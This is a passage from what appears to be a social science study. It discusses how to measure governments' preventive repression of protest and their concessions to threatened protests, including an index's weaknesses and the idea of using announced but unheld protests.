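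That rule is flawed because it gives a month without protest the same score whether people are frightened or content. A government could also improve its score by allowing one small, well-advertised rally each month. Still, the index rose and fell with known episodes of preventive repression, including in some months when protests took place. It also rose when higher export prices gave governments more money, while suppression did not rise. This suggests that governments spend some of the extra income on prevention.

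The same alerts could help measure concessions to threatened protest, which are the hardest to measure. Researchers could list protests that organisers had announced but never held, then find out whether the government had arrested the organisers, met their demands or done neither. Strike notices would provide more cases. This method would still miss concessions made before anyone announced a protest, and organisers might claim credit for decisions the government had already taken. But it would help show whether protests are rare in a country because the government gives way or because the police arrest organisers first.
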